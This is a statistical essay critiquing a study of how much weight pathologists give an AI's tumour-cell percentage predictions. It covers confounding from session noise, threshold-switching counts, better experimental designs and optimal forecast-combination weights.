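The first line is the weighted-average formula with an error term. The second splits the weight into an average weight b, an adjustment s for the person and an adjustment t for the item, which here would be the image. If the average weight is 0.44, a pathologist with an adjustment of +0.30 gives the AI a weight of 0.74 on a typical image, and one with an adjustment of −0.30 gives it 0.14. The pathologists' regression would shift these two people's answers up or down by a few points, but it would use a weight of 0.44 for both.

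Researchers can add other influences to the second line. *Time for an Update* (Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, 2024) did this with 297 participants, who rated how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true before and after seeing the results of invented studies. People who considered themselves more expert on a topic changed their beliefs less, and people with more trust in psychological science changed them more. The pathologists' years of experience could enter the second line in the same way, but Rosbach and colleagues examined experience in a separate regression that predicts the reliance index.

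The other difference is that Rebholz and colleagues force the two weights to add up to 1, while the pathologists' regression estimates b₁ and b₂ separately. The constraint guarantees that w is a share, but without it the data can show whether a weighted average is a reasonable description. If the coefficients were 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the regression would predict 42% plus the intercept when both the pathologist and the AI had said 60%. The answers would be drawn toward some third value, and calling 0.3 "the AI's share" would be misleading.

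### Nearly half the weight on the AI

For all 560 pairs, the coefficient was 0.55 on the independent estimate and 0.44 on the AI prediction. The regression did not constrain the coefficients to sum to 1, but they add up to 0.99, so on average the AI-aided estimates behave like a weighted average of the two values.

For the pathologist who would have said 20% alone and who sees an AI prediction of 40%, the regression gives 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%, before adding the intercept and her personal baseline. This is above the 25% threshold. On the same basis, any AI prediction of 32% or more would move her estimate above the threshold. A pathologist who would have said 30% but sees a prediction of 10% would end up at 20.9%, and the sample would no longer qualify.

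These are averages, and as with the GPs, individual answers may lie well above or below them.

The mean normalised reliance index was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues regard its closeness to 0.44 as support for the index. But because the index does not account for direction, a participant who ignored the AI and merely gave slightly different answers two weeks later would still score above zero. This may be one reason why the mean index is higher than 0.44.

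### Do pathologists prefer an AI that shares their errors?

A single weight of 0.44 would also hide any tendency of pathologists to trust the AI more when it agrees with them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* calls this tendency confirmation bias and looks for it among AI-aided estimates that were off by more than five points.

Its first analysis covers 216 cases in which the independent estimate, the AI prediction and the AI-aided estimate all erred in the same direction. The further the AI was from the independent estimate, the further the final answer was from the AI, with a coefficient of 0.61. This would happen even if participants had no preference for agreement. Rearranging the weighted-average formula gives

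F − A = (1 − w)(I − A)

so a participant who gives every AI prediction a weight of 0.39 ends up 61% of the original distance away from it, whether that distance is large or small. The paper acknowledges that fixed weights could produce this result and adds a second analysis to rule them out.

The second analysis fits the weighted-average regression separately to near and distant AI predictions. The coefficient on the AI's prediction was 0.60 when that prediction was within 15 points of an incorrect independent estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. The paper concludes that agreement made participants rely on the AI more.

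The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The first coefficient comes from only 78 cases and has a standard error of 0.17, while the second has a standard error of 0.06. If we treat the two groups as independent, the difference between them is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also restricted only the group with near predictions to answers that stayed wrong in the same direction as the AI, which leaves out any participant who moved past the truth to the other side. The students and GPs in the earlier studies showed the opposite pattern, tending to give less weight to advice that was very close to their own view.

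### Smaller errors on average

AI assistance made the estimates more accurate. Across timed and untimed images, participants missed the correct percentage by an average of 14.4 points when working alone and 12.0 points with the AI. This reduction of about a sixth was statistically significant.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task or from having seen the images before, because every participant worked alone first and with the AI second. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the rounds to limit this, but no group repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how much participants would have improved anyway.

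Large errors remained common even with help. Of the 560 AI-aided estimates, 203 were within five points of the truth, and 172 were off by more than five but no more than twelve. The other 185, about a third, were off by more than twelve points, and the worst was off by 79.

### Changing sides at 25%

A smaller average error does not guarantee better decisions about which samples to test. Suppose the truth is 70% and a pathologist moves from 50% to 60% after seeing the AI prediction. Her error falls by ten points, but she would pass the sample for sequencing at either estimate. On another image the truth is 22%, and she moves from 20% to 26%. Her error grows by two points, and she now passes a sample that should fail. Her average error over the two images has fallen, but she has made one more wrong decision.

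Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the truth. In 67 of the 560 cases, a participant whose independent estimate was on the opposite side from the AI switched to the AI's side. In 29 of these cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it created one. Those 38 negative consultations make up 6.8% of all AI-aided estimates (rounded to 7% in the paper), and half of them came from the timed images.

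On this measure, participants who switched to the AI's side lost slightly more than they gained. The count is incomplete, though, because it leaves out participants who started on the AI's side and then crossed to the other, which can happen when someone judges an image again after two weeks. For the same reason, the AI did not necessarily cause all 67 switches. Someone who wrote 24% the first time might have written 26% the second time without the AI.

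The 7% is the share of all 560 cases that were negative consultations, not the chance that a pathologist will follow a wrong prediction. Many of the 560 could not have been negative consultations, because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. To find out how often a wrong prediction overturned a correct judgment, we would have to divide the 38 by the number of cases in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong.

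The design limits that number. For each image where the AI was on the wrong side of 25%, at most 28 participants could have been right without it. The table shows, for different numbers of such images, the maximum number of opportunities and the lowest rate consistent with 38 negative consultations.

| Images with the AI on the wrong side | Most opportunities possible | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
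| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

The 38 cases must have come from more than one image, but probably not many more than ten, because the network's detections were highly accurate on about half of the 20 images. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist would have been right, the pathologist probably ended up with the AI's answer at least 14% of the time, twice the published figure. The true rate is likely to be a good deal higher, because a bad count puts the AI on the wrong side of 25% only if the error is large enough, and participants working alone were not always right.

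Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review of other medical studies. They take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across clinical settings. But a rate calculated over all cases depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how people respond. If the same pathologists had used a detector with twice as many errors of the same kind, their rate would have been about 14%. Two studies can therefore report the same percentage even though clinicians in one follow wrong advice far more readily.

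The 7% comes from an online experiment in which participants judged images from public collections, and no patients received their answers. The trade magazine The Pathologist nevertheless quotes a report in which the figure "represents real patients receiving wrong answers". The figure also can't be used to predict what would happen in a hospital, because that would depend on how often the hospital's software is wrong and how many of its samples are close enough to 25% for an error to matter.

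### How Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight

Rosbach and colleagues describe the effect as moderate anchoring. Participants gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own judgment. The AI still influenced them, though less, when its estimate was further from the truth than the one they had made alone. Rosbach and colleagues warn that relying on AI helps when the system is accurate but can harm patients when it is wrong.

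The paper also compares its regression coefficient of 0.44 with the roughly 0.30 typical of advice research, and with the mean of about 0.45 that Logg, Minson and Moore found for advice from algorithms in 2019. It suggests that people may adopt advice from algorithms more readily than advice from humans. The comparison needs some caution because both benchmarks are averages of ratios. In the forecasting experiment mentioned earlier, the regression weight for the personal AI was 0.14 higher than the mean ratio, and a difference of that size could account for much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.30.

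The authors do not think automation bias was the main pattern. They say the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessment, since the pathologists switched to the AI's side only 67 times. As with the 7%, whether 67 is low depends on how often the AI and the participant disagreed to begin with. Sixty-seven switches would be a sign of deference if there were 100 disagreements, but not if there were 300.

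The paper lists several reasons why the results might differ elsewhere. The 28 participants were volunteers from an existing professional network. They had no clinical information about the patients and could not look at other views of the slide, so they may have worked less carefully than they do in their own laboratories. The prototypes may have increased their trust in the AI. The time pressure also came from a countdown for each image, whereas on a normal working day it comes from the number of cases waiting.

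They also point out that the size of the effects depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the people using it. This applies to both the weight and the count of negative consultations. Participants could look at the coloured dots and judge whether the network had done well on an image. If the detector had been accurate on nearly every image, the same 28 people might have given its predictions a weight much higher than 0.44, with good reason.

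## What the regression cannot separate from anchoring

The participants made their independent estimates two weeks before they saw the AI predictions. The coefficient of 0.44 is their weight on the AI only if those estimates match what they would have said unaided on the later day. Pathologists often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, and Rosbach and colleagues had no unaided estimates from the later day.

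A pathologist might independently estimate 20% for an image where the AI prediction is 40%. If she ignores the AI two weeks later, looks at the image afresh and writes 26%, her weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3, although the AI had no influence on her. She could also have written 14%, for a ratio of −0.3, but such changes don't cancel out over many images because the AI prediction tends to follow the true percentage. Her first answer was well below that prediction, so it was more likely one of her low readings than one of her high ones. A fresh look will therefore raise her estimate more often than lower it.

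Statisticians call this residual confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data for 120 summer days. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people die in swimming pools, so ice cream sales and pool deaths correlate at 0.49. The correlation vanishes when the analysis controls for the recorded temperature. If the analysis instead controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a correlation of 0.33 remains, and ice cream sales seem to predict deaths independently of temperature. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false result was statistically significant 92% of the time.

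A pathologist's first estimate is like the heat rating, a noisy record of how the image looks to her. The AI prediction tracks the same underlying quantity, as ice cream sales track heat, so its coefficient picks up some of what the noisy record misses. A larger study would not fix this. Westfall and Yarkoni show that false positives become more common as the sample grows, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays biased. Knowing exactly which number was on the screen does not fix it either. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows that noise in one predictor can inflate the coefficient of another, even one measured without error.

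### The coefficient for a clinician who ignores the AI

Let J be the estimate that a clinician would give alone on the second day. If she combines it with the AI prediction, her AI-aided estimate is

F = (1 − w)J + wA

Nobody observes J, but we can predict it from the two numbers on record:

J = k + dI + cA + error

Here k is a constant, and d and c are the coefficients that predict J best. For a clinician who ignores the AI, F is simply J, so c is the AI coefficient that the regression would find for her. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the two coefficients that the regression finds for any other clinician:

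b₁ = (1 − w)d

b₂ = w + (1 − w)c

The measured AI coefficient, b₂, is therefore larger than the true weight whenever c is positive.

To find c, we can split the independent estimate into the truth, a lasting error that would be the same on both days, and session noise, which changes when the clinician reads the case again on another day. J contains the same truth and lasting error, with new session noise. The AI prediction is the truth plus the AI's own error. Suppose that all these parts are independent of one another. For a regression with two predictors, the standard formula is

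c = [var(I) × cov(J, A) − cov(I, A) × cov(J, I)] / D

where D = var(I) × var(A) − cov(I, A)². The variance (var) measures how much a quantity varies, and the covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities vary together. D is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the two predictors.

The AI prediction shares only the truth with I and with J, so both of those covariances equal the variance of the truth. I and J share the truth and the lasting error, so the variance of I exceeds their covariance by exactly the variance of the session noise. The formula reduces to

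c = (session-noise variance × truth variance) / D

With no session noise, c is zero, because the clinician's first estimate is exactly what she would say on the second day. It is also zero if every image has the same true percentage, because the AI prediction then doesn't help predict her second reading. Otherwise c is positive and rises steadily with session noise.

Some assumed values, not measured in the experiment, illustrate how large c can be. Let the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and let the clinician's total error and the AI's error each have a standard deviation of 15. The variances are then 625, 225 and 225, and D is 850² − 625² = 331,875. If all the clinician's error is session noise, c is 225 × 625 / 331,875, or 0.42, so a clinician who never looked at the AI prediction would appear to give it a weight of 0.42.

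The table gives the true weight implied by the published 0.44, using w = (0.44 − c) / (1 − c). The last two columns give the corresponding coefficient on the independent estimate and the sum of the two coefficients.

| Share of the clinician's error that is session noise | c | True w if the AI coefficient is 0.44 | Coefficient on the independent estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
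| Half | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| None | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The same measured coefficient can therefore come from people who almost ignore the AI or from people who give it nearly half the weight. Rebholz and colleagues treat the initial judgment as an outside input to the final one. This is reasonable when a person has just made the initial judgment and can still see it, but after two weeks it only approximates the judgment that person would make now.

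### A reliance index of one half

The mean normalised reliance index of 0.51 has the same weakness. For a clinician who ignores the AI, the index compares the distance between her two readings with the distance between her second reading and the AI prediction. If each of these three numbers is the truth plus an independent random error from the same distribution, her first reading and the AI prediction are statistically interchangeable.

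If her first reading is 20, the AI prediction is 40 and her second reading is 26, the index is 6 / (14 + 6), or 0.3. It is just as likely that the first reading is 40 and the AI prediction is 20, which gives an index of 14 / (6 + 14), or 0.7. Swapping these two numbers always changes an index of R to 1 − R, so a clinician who makes no use of the AI has an average index of exactly 0.5, almost the published figure.

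Real pathologists probably have some lasting error, which makes their two readings more alike and lowers the index. If the AI is more accurate than they are, the index rises. A mean of 0.51 is therefore compatible with some reliance on the AI but doesn't show that there was any. Its closeness to the regression coefficient doesn't show reliance either, because session noise raises both figures.

### What a sum of 0.99 rules out

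The published coefficients, 0.55 and 0.44, add up to 0.99. In the table, the sum is only 0.85 when all the clinician's error is session noise, so the published result is strong evidence against that row. The middle row's coefficients, 0.51 and 0.44, are much closer to the published ones, and data from only 20 images may not be enough to tell that row from the last.

But the sums in the table depend on an assumption about the AI. If its errors are independent of the truth, its predictions vary more than the true percentages do, and its highest predictions tend to be too high. Imagine instead a calibrated AI, meaning that the images for which it predicts 40% really do contain 40% tumour cells on average, and likewise for every other prediction. Its errors are then independent of its predictions, and the formula becomes

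c = session-noise variance / (session-noise variance + lasting-error variance + AI-error variance)

With such an AI, the coefficients for a clinician who ignores it always sum to 1. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and the clinician's errors are all session noise with a standard deviation of 12, then c is 144 / (144 + 182), or 0.44, and the coefficient on her independent estimate is 0.56. These are nearly the published values, even though she gives the AI's prediction no weight.

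A sum near 1 therefore rules out the combination of high session noise and an AI whose errors are large and independent of the truth, but not a weight of zero. Rosbach and colleagues published their data, so readers could easily check how well calibrated the 20 predictions were.

Their accuracy results are better evidence that the participants used the AI. A second unaided reading should be about as inaccurate as the first, yet the average error fell by a sixth. If the AI's errors were as large as the participants' and independent of them, a weight of about 0.2 would produce that improvement, and a weight of 0.44 would cut the error by more than a quarter. The weight would have to be higher if the AI was less accurate or tended to make the same mistakes as the participants. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, so this check is rough, but it makes a weight of zero unlikely.

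### How far pathologists' answers move on rereading

The missing quantity is the size of the session noise. Kazdal, Rempel and colleagues measured something close to it in *Conventional and semi-automatic histopathological analysis of tumor cell content for multigene sequencing* (2021). Nineteen people from eight German pathology institutes estimated the tumour cell percentage in images of lung cancer. Seven were board-certified pathologists, seven were in training and five were not pathologists. The 120 images included 20 duplicates rotated by 180 degrees.

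The two estimates for the same tissue differed by 10.1 points on average with the standard stain, which was also used in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, and by 7.6 points with a stain that highlights the nuclei of these tumour cells. The board-certified pathologists were the most consistent group and gave exactly the same answer both times in 35% of cases. Two image-analysis programs were also tested, after a pathologist had trained them on each image, and the same program's two estimates differed by only 2.2 points on the standard stain.

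If session noise follows a normal distribution, an average difference of 10.1 points between two readings means the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 9 points. In the earlier example, where the clinician's total error was 15, this noise accounts for 36% of the error variance. That makes c 0.15, so a measured coefficient of 0.44 corresponds to a true weight of 0.34.

That figure is only a guess for the pathologist experiment, and the noise there could well have been larger. Rosbach and colleagues chose difficult images, left two weeks between readings and put half the images under a countdown, which may make answers less repeatable. If the session noise were 12 points instead of 9, the true weight would be 0.23. The noise could also have been smaller, because Kazdal and colleagues' average includes five people who were not pathologists, and the most experienced participants were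 more consistent.

Studies that compare one pathologist with another can't fill the gap. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists' estimates for 136 slides had a correlation of only 0.32 and differed by more than 20 points on 37% of the slides. *Automated and Manual Quantification of Tumour Cellularity in Digital Slides* (Akbar, Peikari and colleagues, 2019) reports much better agreement between two pathologists judging small patches of breast tissue, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement in each study comes from lasting habits, such as one reader always counting high. These don't contribute to c, because they affect the same person's first and second readings equally.

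### Good advice or a bad first estimate

Rosbach and colleagues also divided their cases by the quality of the advice. In the 297 cases where the AI prediction was closer to the truth than the participant's independent estimate, the coefficient on the AI prediction was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.80) and the coefficient on the independent estimate was 0.26. In the 234 cases where the AI prediction was further away, the coefficients were 0.30 (0.22 to 0.37) and 0.64.

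The sorting creates a difference even among people who give every prediction the same weight, so the difference doesn't by itself show that pathologists can tell a good prediction from a bad one. They may have had some success, since they had the coloured dots to help them.

The AI can be closer to the truth because its prediction is unusually good or because the participant's first estimate is unusually bad. The group of cases where the AI is closer therefore contains a disproportionate number of first estimates with large errors. Part of each such error is session noise, which will not recur two weeks later, so the participant's second reading would tend to be closer to the truth, and thus to the AI's prediction, even without the AI. In the other group, the first estimates are unusually accurate, so the AI's prediction has much less session noise to offset.

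If the errors are normally distributed, we can calculate the size of this effect for the earlier example. After the cases are sorted, the error variance in the first group is 368 for the first estimates and 82 for the AI predictions. In the second group, the two variances are swapped. If all the clinician's error is session noise and she ignores the AI, her AI coefficient is 0.74 in the first group and 0.16 in the second. The value of 0.74 that Rosbach and colleagues found for good advice could therefore arise without any reliance on the AI.

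If half the error is session noise and the true weight is 0.29 in every case, the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.35, so sorting alone accounts for 0.20 of the published difference of 0.44. If session noise is 9 points and the true weight is 0.34, the coefficients are about 0.52 and 0.38, and sorting accounts for roughly a third of the difference. On these assumptions, the participants did give good predictions more weight, but the difference was considerably smaller than the published coefficients of 0.74 and 0.30 suggest.

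Sorting the cases by the AI's error alone, without using the first estimate, would avoid selecting bad first readings, but it would not make the groups fully comparable. An accurate AI prediction is more informative about the truth, and so about the second reading, than an inaccurate one, so c would still be higher for the better predictions.

### Twenty predictions for 560 answers

Everyone saw the same AI prediction for a given image, so the regression can only estimate the AI's influence by comparing different images. If something else about an image raises everyone's second answer, and the AI prediction for that image happens to be high, the estimate of the AI's influence will include that effect.

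The missing baseline for each image also makes the AI coefficient look more precise than it is. If just 10% of the unexplained variation is common to everyone looking at the same image, the correct standard error for the coefficient is nearly twice the one that ignores this shared variation.

Neuroscientists have made the same mistake with the pictures and words they show people in brain scanners. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains that an analysis without random effects for the stimuli supports conclusions only about the stimuli in the study. Adding those effects often shrank standardised results by half or more. The AI coefficient of 0.44 is large enough that it would probably stay clearly above zero after such a correction. But we would be less certain of its value on another 20 images, and smaller differences between coefficients might no longer be distinguishable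 from chance.

Correlation between the two predictors also makes the estimated coefficients less precise. Rosbach and colleagues warn that the coefficients are hard to interpret when the person and the AI judge from the same information. In the example with assumed values, the independent estimate and the AI prediction have a correlation of 0.74, which makes the standard errors about 50% larger than they would be with uncorrelated predictors. More images would solve this problem, but they would not remove the bias that arises only when there is session noise and the predictors are correlated.

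### Crossing the threshold without advice

Session noise also affects the count of negative consultations, because some of the 67 switches to the AI's side of the 25% threshold would probably have happened on a second reading without the AI.

Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report how often pathologists' scores cross a cutoff on rereading in a related task. PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells, and the percentage of tumour cells that carry it helps decide whether a patient with lung cancer receives a particular immunotherapy. Pathologists on a two-day course scored 15 cases without AI on the first day, then scored the same cases under different labels on the second, also without AI. The score crossed the 50% cutoff in 380 of the 4,441 pairs of readings (8.6%) and the 1% cutoff in 4.1% of pairs.

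If 8.6% of the 560 pairs in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had crossed the 25% line on rereading, about 48 would have crossed without the AI. Only crossings that ended on the AI's side would count as switches. If half of them did, 24 of the 67 switches would have happened anyway. The true number could be higher or lower, because the course's organisers had chosen many cases near the cutoffs, which makes crossings more common, but its participants had just received training and reread the cases after one day, which should make them rarer.

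The AI therefore can't have caused all 38 negative consultations. The same problem affects the estimate that pathologists ended up with the AI's wrong answer at least 14% of the time when they would have been right alone. That figure measures how often a right first answer became a wrong second one, and some of those changes would have happened without the AI.

### Designs that would identify the weight

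The most direct remedy is to randomly assign some participants to judge the images again two weeks later, still without the AI. Researchers could then estimate c by regressing these participants' second answers on their first answers and the unseen AI predictions. If c were 0.20 and the coefficient in the AI group were 0.44, the true weight would be (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.30. The same group would also show how much accuracy improves with practice and how often people cross 25% unaided.

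Repeated readings would also allow a statistical correction. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for a measurement's reliability instead of assuming it is perfect. Researchers who studied radiologists with AI assistance likewise corrected for measurement error in the unaided assessments.

A partial check is possible with the existing data by averaging the 28 participants' first estimates and their AI-aided estimates for each image, then running the regression on those averages. If session noise is independent between people, averaging divides its variance by 28. In the example where all the clinician's error is session noise, c falls from 0.42 to 0.03. The averaged regression has only 20 data points, and it assumes that the group's average answers in the second round would have been the same as in the first without the AI. Still, a coefficient that stayed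 near 0.44 would be much better evidence of reliance than the published one.

Another design records the independent estimate just before the advice appears, as in the GP study. *National digital pathology projects in Switzerland* describes a study of this kind, in which 69 participants estimated the tumour cell percentage in ten images of colorectal tumours, then did so again with the algorithm's result laid over the same images. Because the two answers were minutes apart instead of weeks, far less of the change should come from session noise. But people who have just given a number may hold on to it more than they would in ordinary work, where the AI's number may be on the screen from the start.

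Randomising the AI prediction avoids both problems. Suppose half the participants see a prediction of 30% for an image and the other half see 50%. If their average answers are 33% and 41%, a 20-point difference in the prediction has produced an 8-point difference in the answers, so the weight is 8/20, or 0.4. Participants don't need to give an independent estimate, because random assignment makes the two groups' unaided judgments equal on average. Because participants see different predictions for the same image, the analysis can also include a separate baseline for each image.

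Researchers may be able to show participants different predictions for the same image without inventing any. Rosbach and colleagues trained their network five times from different random starting points and kept the best version. Where the five versions disagree about an image, researchers could randomly assign each participant to one version and show its prediction with the coloured dots that belong to it. Invented predictions might lack the realistic errors that Rosbach and colleagues wanted participants to face when they chose a working network. Participants might also stop trusting the system if they noticed that an invented number didn't match the dots.

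The resulting weight would include the influence of the dots as well as the percentage. If a pathologist notices from the dots that she overlooked a cluster of tumour cells and raises her estimate, she has moved toward the AI's estimate because she checked its work. Some participants would have to see the dots without the percentage to separate this effect from the percentage's influence.

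## How much weight an AI prediction deserves

Suppose an experiment with randomised predictions finds that pathologists give the AI a weight of 0.4. To judge whether that weight is too high or too low, we also need to know how accurate the AI is compared with the pathologists. The more accurate it is relative to them, the more they should follow it.

The best weight depends on s_I, the standard deviation of the error in the clinician's independent estimate; s_A, the standard deviation of the error in the AI prediction; and r, the correlation between the two errors. The correlation is 0 if the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and close to 1 if both tend to go wrong on the same images in the same direction. Assume that neither the clinician's estimate nor the AI prediction is too high or too low on average.

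The error of a weighted average is the weighted average of the two errors, so its expected square is

(1 − w)²s_I² + w²s_A² + 2w(1 − w)r s_I s_A

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At the bottom its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)s_I² + 2w s_A² + 2(1 − 2w)r s_I s_A = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight, w*:

w* = (s_I² − r s_I s_A) / (s_I² + s_A² − 2r s_I s_A)

Bates and Granger proposed this method in 1969 for combining two economic forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). The table applies it to a clinician and an AI.

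| Clinician's typical error | AI's typical error | Correlation | Best weight on the AI | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 13.0 |

When the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, so even the less accurate estimate is useful. Correlated errors cancel less, so the less accurate estimate adds little except its own extra error, and the best weighting shifts toward the more accurate one.

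Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weight stays between 0 and 1 only if the correlation between the two errors is below the smaller error divided by the larger. If the clinician's error is 15 and the AI's is 10, that limit is 0.67. At a correlation of 0.8 the best weight on the AI prediction is 1.24, so a clinician whose independent estimate is 20 and who sees an AI prediction of 40 should answer about 45. She and the AI mostly make the same mistakes, but hers are larger, so the truth tends to lie beyond the AI prediction. Researchers who clip the weight of such an answer to 1 may be treating the best response as an anomaly.

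### The 50% benchmark

Rosbach and colleagues state that it is generally rational to give a recommendation 50% of the weight in a final estimate if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. They take this from Bailey and colleagues, who make the same assumptions.

In the table, the best weight is 0.50 at either correlation when the clinician and the AI are equally accurate. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive this as a general result for two unbiased forecasts. Independent errors are not enough to make equal weights best, because the best weight is then 0.69, 0.31 or 0.50, depending on who is more accurate.

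The equal-weighting benchmark makes sense in most advice experiments because the advisor is usually another participant. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain that when both people come from the same population and nothing is known about their relative skill, it is best to assume they are equally accurate. But if the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight on the advice is 75%. A neural network does not come from the population of pathologists, so there is no reason to start by assuming that it and a pathologist are equally accurate.

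### What a wrong weight costs

Small departures from the best weight do little harm because the curve is nearly flat at the bottom. The extra error variance is

(w − w*)² × (s_I² + s_A² − 2r s_I s_A)

The second factor is the variance of the gap between the two estimates. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15, this variance is 450. The error variance of the final estimate is then 112.5 at the best weight of 0.5, 130.5 at a weight of 0.3 and 225 at a weight of 0. A clinician who gives the AI a weight of 0.3 therefore gets 84% of the possible reduction. At the pathologists' weight of 0.44, the error variance would be 114.1, almost the minimum.

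The same weight of 0.44 can be far too low if the AI is much more accurate than the clinician. Suppose her typical error is 15 and the AI's is 5. The best weight on the AI's prediction is then 0.9, which gives a typical error of 4.7. A weight of 0.44 gives a typical error of 8.7, so she would do much better to copy the AI's number and have a typical error of 5.

Clinicians have to guess these error sizes. Bednarik and Schultze examined the effect of misjudging the ratio of the advisor's error variance to one's own. If a clinician's typical error is 15 and the AI's is 10, the ratio is 100 to 225, or 0.44. If she overestimates it threefold, at 1.33, she believes she is more accurate than the AI. She then gives the AI a weight of 0.43, and her final estimate has an error variance of 92. Plain averaging would give 81. Using only the estimate she thought was better, her own, would give 225.

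A rough guess at how much weight to give the AI's prediction is usually safer than relying entirely on either the AI or the clinician. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting estimates by their perceived accuracy works better than weighting them equally when the difference in accuracy is at least moderate and the person has some idea of its size. Equal weighting is better when the difference is small or hard to detect.

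Inconsistent weighting also makes estimates less accurate. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the weight varies at random, unrelated to the errors, the error variance rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap. Both of the earlier groups of pathologists had a mean weight of 0.5. If the errors are again equal and independent, the group that always goes halfway has an error variance of 112.5. In the group split between keeping and adopting, the weights have a variance of 0.25, which adds another 112.5. The total is 225, the same as without the AI, even though the group's mean weight is optimal.

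A weight estimated from a small number of cases is partly random. As a result, combinations with estimated "optimal" weights often do worse than a simple average, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. This limits what a hospital could achieve by calculating the best weight and teaching it to its staff.

### Does any mixture beat both estimates?

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) simulate clinicians who use AI to read images. An "anchor weight" pulls each clinician's final judgment toward the AI's recommendation. In describing the simulation, they claim that a linear combination of two independent judgments is on average more accurate than either alone, whatever the weight.

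Giving the AI's prediction the same weight as the clinician's own estimate can make the final estimate less accurate. If the clinician's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the AI's have a standard deviation of 20, and the two are uncorrelated, equal weights give an error variance of 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 125, compared with 100 for the clinician alone.

The best weight on the AI here is 0.2. The variance curve is symmetrical around that weight, so a weight of 0.4 brings the variance back to 100, and anything higher makes her less accurate than she was alone. When errors are independent, a weighted average beats the better estimate only if the worse one gets less than twice its best weight. Simple averaging does this if the larger error variance is less than three times the smaller.

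A weighted average of the clinician's own estimate and the AI prediction, with weights between 0 and 1, can't have a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two. If the weights are chosen to minimize that error, it can't be larger than the error of the better estimate either. But neither result guarantees that a clinician who is drawn toward an AI prediction will benefit from it.

### Is moving toward the AI a bias?

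Rosbach and colleagues describe anchoring bias as giving disproportionate weight to the first information a person receives, but their test doesn't measure whether the weight is disproportionate. They predicted a systematic shift toward the AI and took the positive coefficient as confirmation. A clinician who gave the AI exactly the best weight would also produce a positive coefficient, and would be classed as biased under this test. By the 50% standard they quote, the participants moved slightly too little toward the AI.

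Rosbach and colleagues' better evidence comes from the cases in which the AI prediction was further from the truth than the participant's independent estimate, where the coefficient on the AI was still 0.30. Participants could see from the coloured dots where the network had gone wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions even when they probably recognised them as less reliable. This is plausible, since Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people move toward advice they know to be useless. A patient who gets the wrong treatment is harmed even if the pathologist had good reason to trust the software.

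Even in those cases, though, 0.30 may not be much too high, because the worse of two estimates can still be informative. Suppose someone tells the clinician which estimate is closer to the truth for each image. In the earlier example of sorted cases, where both estimates had a typical error of 15, the error variances when hers is closer are 82 for her and 368 for the AI, so the best weight on the AI is 82/450, or 0.18.

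In practice, nobody tells the clinician which AI predictions are bad. If she can't recognise them herself, she should give every prediction a weight of 0.5, including those that turn out to be further from the truth than her own estimate, because she can't move halfway toward the good predictions without also doing so for some bad ones.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use a weather forecast to argue that researchers should compare a person's choice with the best one available given what she knew. If she takes an umbrella because rain is likely, she has not made a bad decision even if it stays dry.

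Collins applies similar reasoning to experiments in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which it was in the training examples, but it was much less accurate in the test. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help did worse than those who didn't. Collins argues that they could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI completely, and would then have lost its help when it was right. He treats the AI's answer as a prior, a belief that a person holds before looking at the evidence and should give up only as far as the evidence requires. For example, if one of his children gave him a coin and said it was normal, two heads in a row would barely change his mind.

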